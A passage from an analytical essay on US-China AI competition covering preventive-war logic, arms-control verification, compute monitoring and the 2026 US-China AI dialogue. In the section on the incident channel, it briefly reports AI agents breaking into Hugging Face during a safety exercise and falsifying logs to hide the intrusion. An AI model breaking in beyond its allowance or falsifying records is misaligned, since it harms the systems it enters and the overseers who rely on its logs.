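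Powell found that sudden shifts in power are more dangerous than gradual ones, which supports one of Brundage's points. A faster race might therefore make the commitment problem worse even if it reduced uncertainty.

Kreps's historical example also needs some qualification, because the Cuban missile crisis came after American analysts had corrected their estimates of Soviet missiles. She describes 1945 to 1962 as a time when uncertainty between the superpowers led to repeated crises, including that one.

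Kreps also assumes that governments can follow test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, and her argument depends mostly on this assumption. If development were fast but secret, a government would have less evidence and less time to interpret it, so her essay makes a better case for visible progress than for rapid progress.

### When more information increases the danger

Making progress visible does not always prevent an attack. In the earlier example of hidden growth, secrecy protected a fast-growing state from a rival that was not very suspicious. Better information therefore helps most when suspicion is already high.

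A verified agreement can do more than provide information if it also limits what the rising state does. Proof that this state had stopped short of the dangerous stage might reassure its rivals. Certainty that it would soon have AGI would not, because it could not bind itself to use its power gently.

Verification has its own risks. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement needs enough inspection to show that neither side is cheating, but the same inspection may reveal weaknesses that help an attacker. If no level of inspection is both sufficient and safe, the two states keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

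The condition for an attack shows how this could happen. Suppose again that L is 1 and C is 0.2. A suspects with probability 0.4 that B is near a decisive advantage, but it knows so little about B's facilities that an attack would succeed only three times in ten. A would attack only if its suspicion were above two thirds, so it waits. B then admits inspectors. They find nothing alarming, and A's suspicion falls to 0.3. But the inspectors have also learned where the computers are and how the power supply works, so an attack would now succeed eight times in ten. That lowers the threshold for attacking to 0.25, and A attacks even though it suspects B less than it did before the inspection.

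This trade-off may be especially severe for AI. Inspectors could learn how to damage a data centre and how to copy what it had produced. MAIM, under which states would leave their projects open to sabotage, adds to the first danger. A total count of chips reveals less than a tour of a laboratory, but it also proves less.

Information can also affect how carefully competitors build their systems. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

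Suppose two teams have capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each regards a victory for the other as no better than a disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the leader can set its safety level only as high as the size of its lead, because the other team could overtake a more cautious leader by being less careful. The average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster rises to about 67 per cent.

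The average combines races that information makes safer with races that it makes more dangerous. A team that discovers it has a lead of 0.8 can choose a safety level of 0.8, which is safer than in a race without this information. Information improves safety in this way in one race in four, when the lead is above 0.5. It makes the race more dangerous when it reveals that the teams are close together, as leading American and Chinese developers seem to be.

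The result depends on the assumption that the smallest lead wins everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager refined the model by varying how decisive a lead is. If a slightly better system brings only slightly better odds of winning, a team gains less by cutting corners when it learns that the race is close. Whether openness is dangerous therefore depends partly on how much the winner of an AI race would win, which is also where Fearon disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja.

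The model weakens the assumption that publishing every laboratory's progress must make a race safer. It does not show that transparency leads to war, because it covers accidents rather than attacks.

### What monitoring of compute could verify

Most proposals for verification start with computing power, because advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage describes a supply chain that runs mainly through Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. Governments could use this supply chain to track where the chips go. Tracking would become harder if China made more of its own chips, though the factories would still be large and expensive enough to notice.

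| Question | What monitoring of compute could show |
|---|---|
| How many advanced chips does a country have? | A fairly good estimate, as long as few factories make them |
| Who is using them? | Only part of the answer, since a company can use a data centre abroad |
| Is a large training run under way? | Possibly, with access to the site or special devices on the chips |
| How capable is the resulting model? | Very little without testing the model itself |
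| Has the country copied or stolen a model? | Almost nothing |
| Is the work civilian or military? | Almost nothing from outside |

Chinese companies have reportedly flown suitcases of hard drives abroad to get around American chip controls, so a count of the chips inside China would leave out some of the compute they use.

Brundage suggests that states could show what most of their chips are doing and reduce the unexplained remainder, which he calls "dark compute", to an acceptable level. A chip can perform only so many calculations a second, so the size of the remainder limits what a state could do in secret. If a dangerous training run would take 100,000 chips three months, a state with 50,000 unexplained chips would need at least six months. Its rivals would have that long to notice, provided they knew the run's size in advance.

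The acceptable remainder would have to shrink as developers learned to use compute more efficiently. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 14 months, those 50,000 chips could reach the same capability in three months of training after one such halving. Inspectors would have to keep revising the limit without knowing exactly what the laboratories had discovered.

Special hardware might confirm that a chip had not done certain kinds of work, without revealing the work. Such devices would ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Brundage thinks that combining hardware and software checks could work for the most advanced systems, but not for the many smaller ones. He also notes that earlier arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation, and he wants governments to start before a crisis forces them to.

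Compute monitoring could therefore correct some important errors, such as a tenfold overestimate of a rival's chips, much as satellites corrected the forecasts of Soviet missiles. Monitoring could do much less about fears of a new method, a stolen model or a secret military use.

Vaynman and Volpe (2025) doubt that traditional arms control can overcome these problems. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military AI is hard to distinguish from civilian AI and the technology is highly integrated. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for instance by using separate hardware or watermarks that others could check. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to profitable markets.

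The proposal would help members reassure rivals about marked systems. But a government planning a surprise would have no reason to mark its system honestly. A general-purpose civilian model might also be useful to an army almost as soon as it was finished. The cartel would help most in preventing accidental confusion between governments that already wanted to avoid a fight.

Other ways of preventing an attack need less knowledge of the rival. Mueller lists three: making an attack likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and offering the potential attacker something better than war. Retaliation is the hardest to rely on, because the victim of sabotage or a cyberattack may not know who was responsible. Making an attack likely to fail includes hiding and hardening AI facilities, which is nearly the opposite of what MAIM recommends. Hiding and hardening facilities lowers w, so a state must be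 more suspicious before it attacks, but hiding them also gives it more reason to be suspicious.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this idea to American policy. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against rivals' military uses of AI, regardless of who reaches AGI first. A country that could survive a period of inferiority would have less to fear from a mistaken estimate, but nobody knows which AI capabilities it would have to survive.

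### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The American government calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the two sides would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's foreign ministry described the talks as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

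On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in control of them. He also said the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

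Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The United States had tightened its chip export controls days earlier, and China had threatened countermeasures. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the leaders agreed on minimum safety rules, but the other accounts do not describe any.

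The most specific result concerns military decisions. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed people should always be involved in them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. China's state news agency was less specific, quoting Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). President Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

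An agreement on human control might reduce the danger of Brundage's flash wars if both armed forces followed it, but neither side has announced a way to check that the other does. The agreement would barely reduce the danger of a deliberate preventive attack, because human leaders who misread a rival's progress could still order one.

The incident channel deals with a different misunderstanding, in which one country mistakes an AI accident for an attack. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July 2026 and falsified logs to try to hide it. If American agents did the same to a Chinese network, China might suspect the American government. A prompt warning could help, but a government that had ordered the intrusion would also call it an accident. The warning would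 be more convincing if it arrived before the victim had noticed the intrusion, or came with technical evidence that the sender had reason to keep secret.

The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest September agreement might already be close to the most the relationship could support. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits.

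Reports from late November say the two governments have agreed to create the incident channel, but don't describe it as in use. Nothing the governments have announced would let either side inspect the other's laboratories, count its chips or test its unreleased models. The planned exchange on testing methods comes closest, because two governments that measured models the same way could more easily compare what they already knew. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
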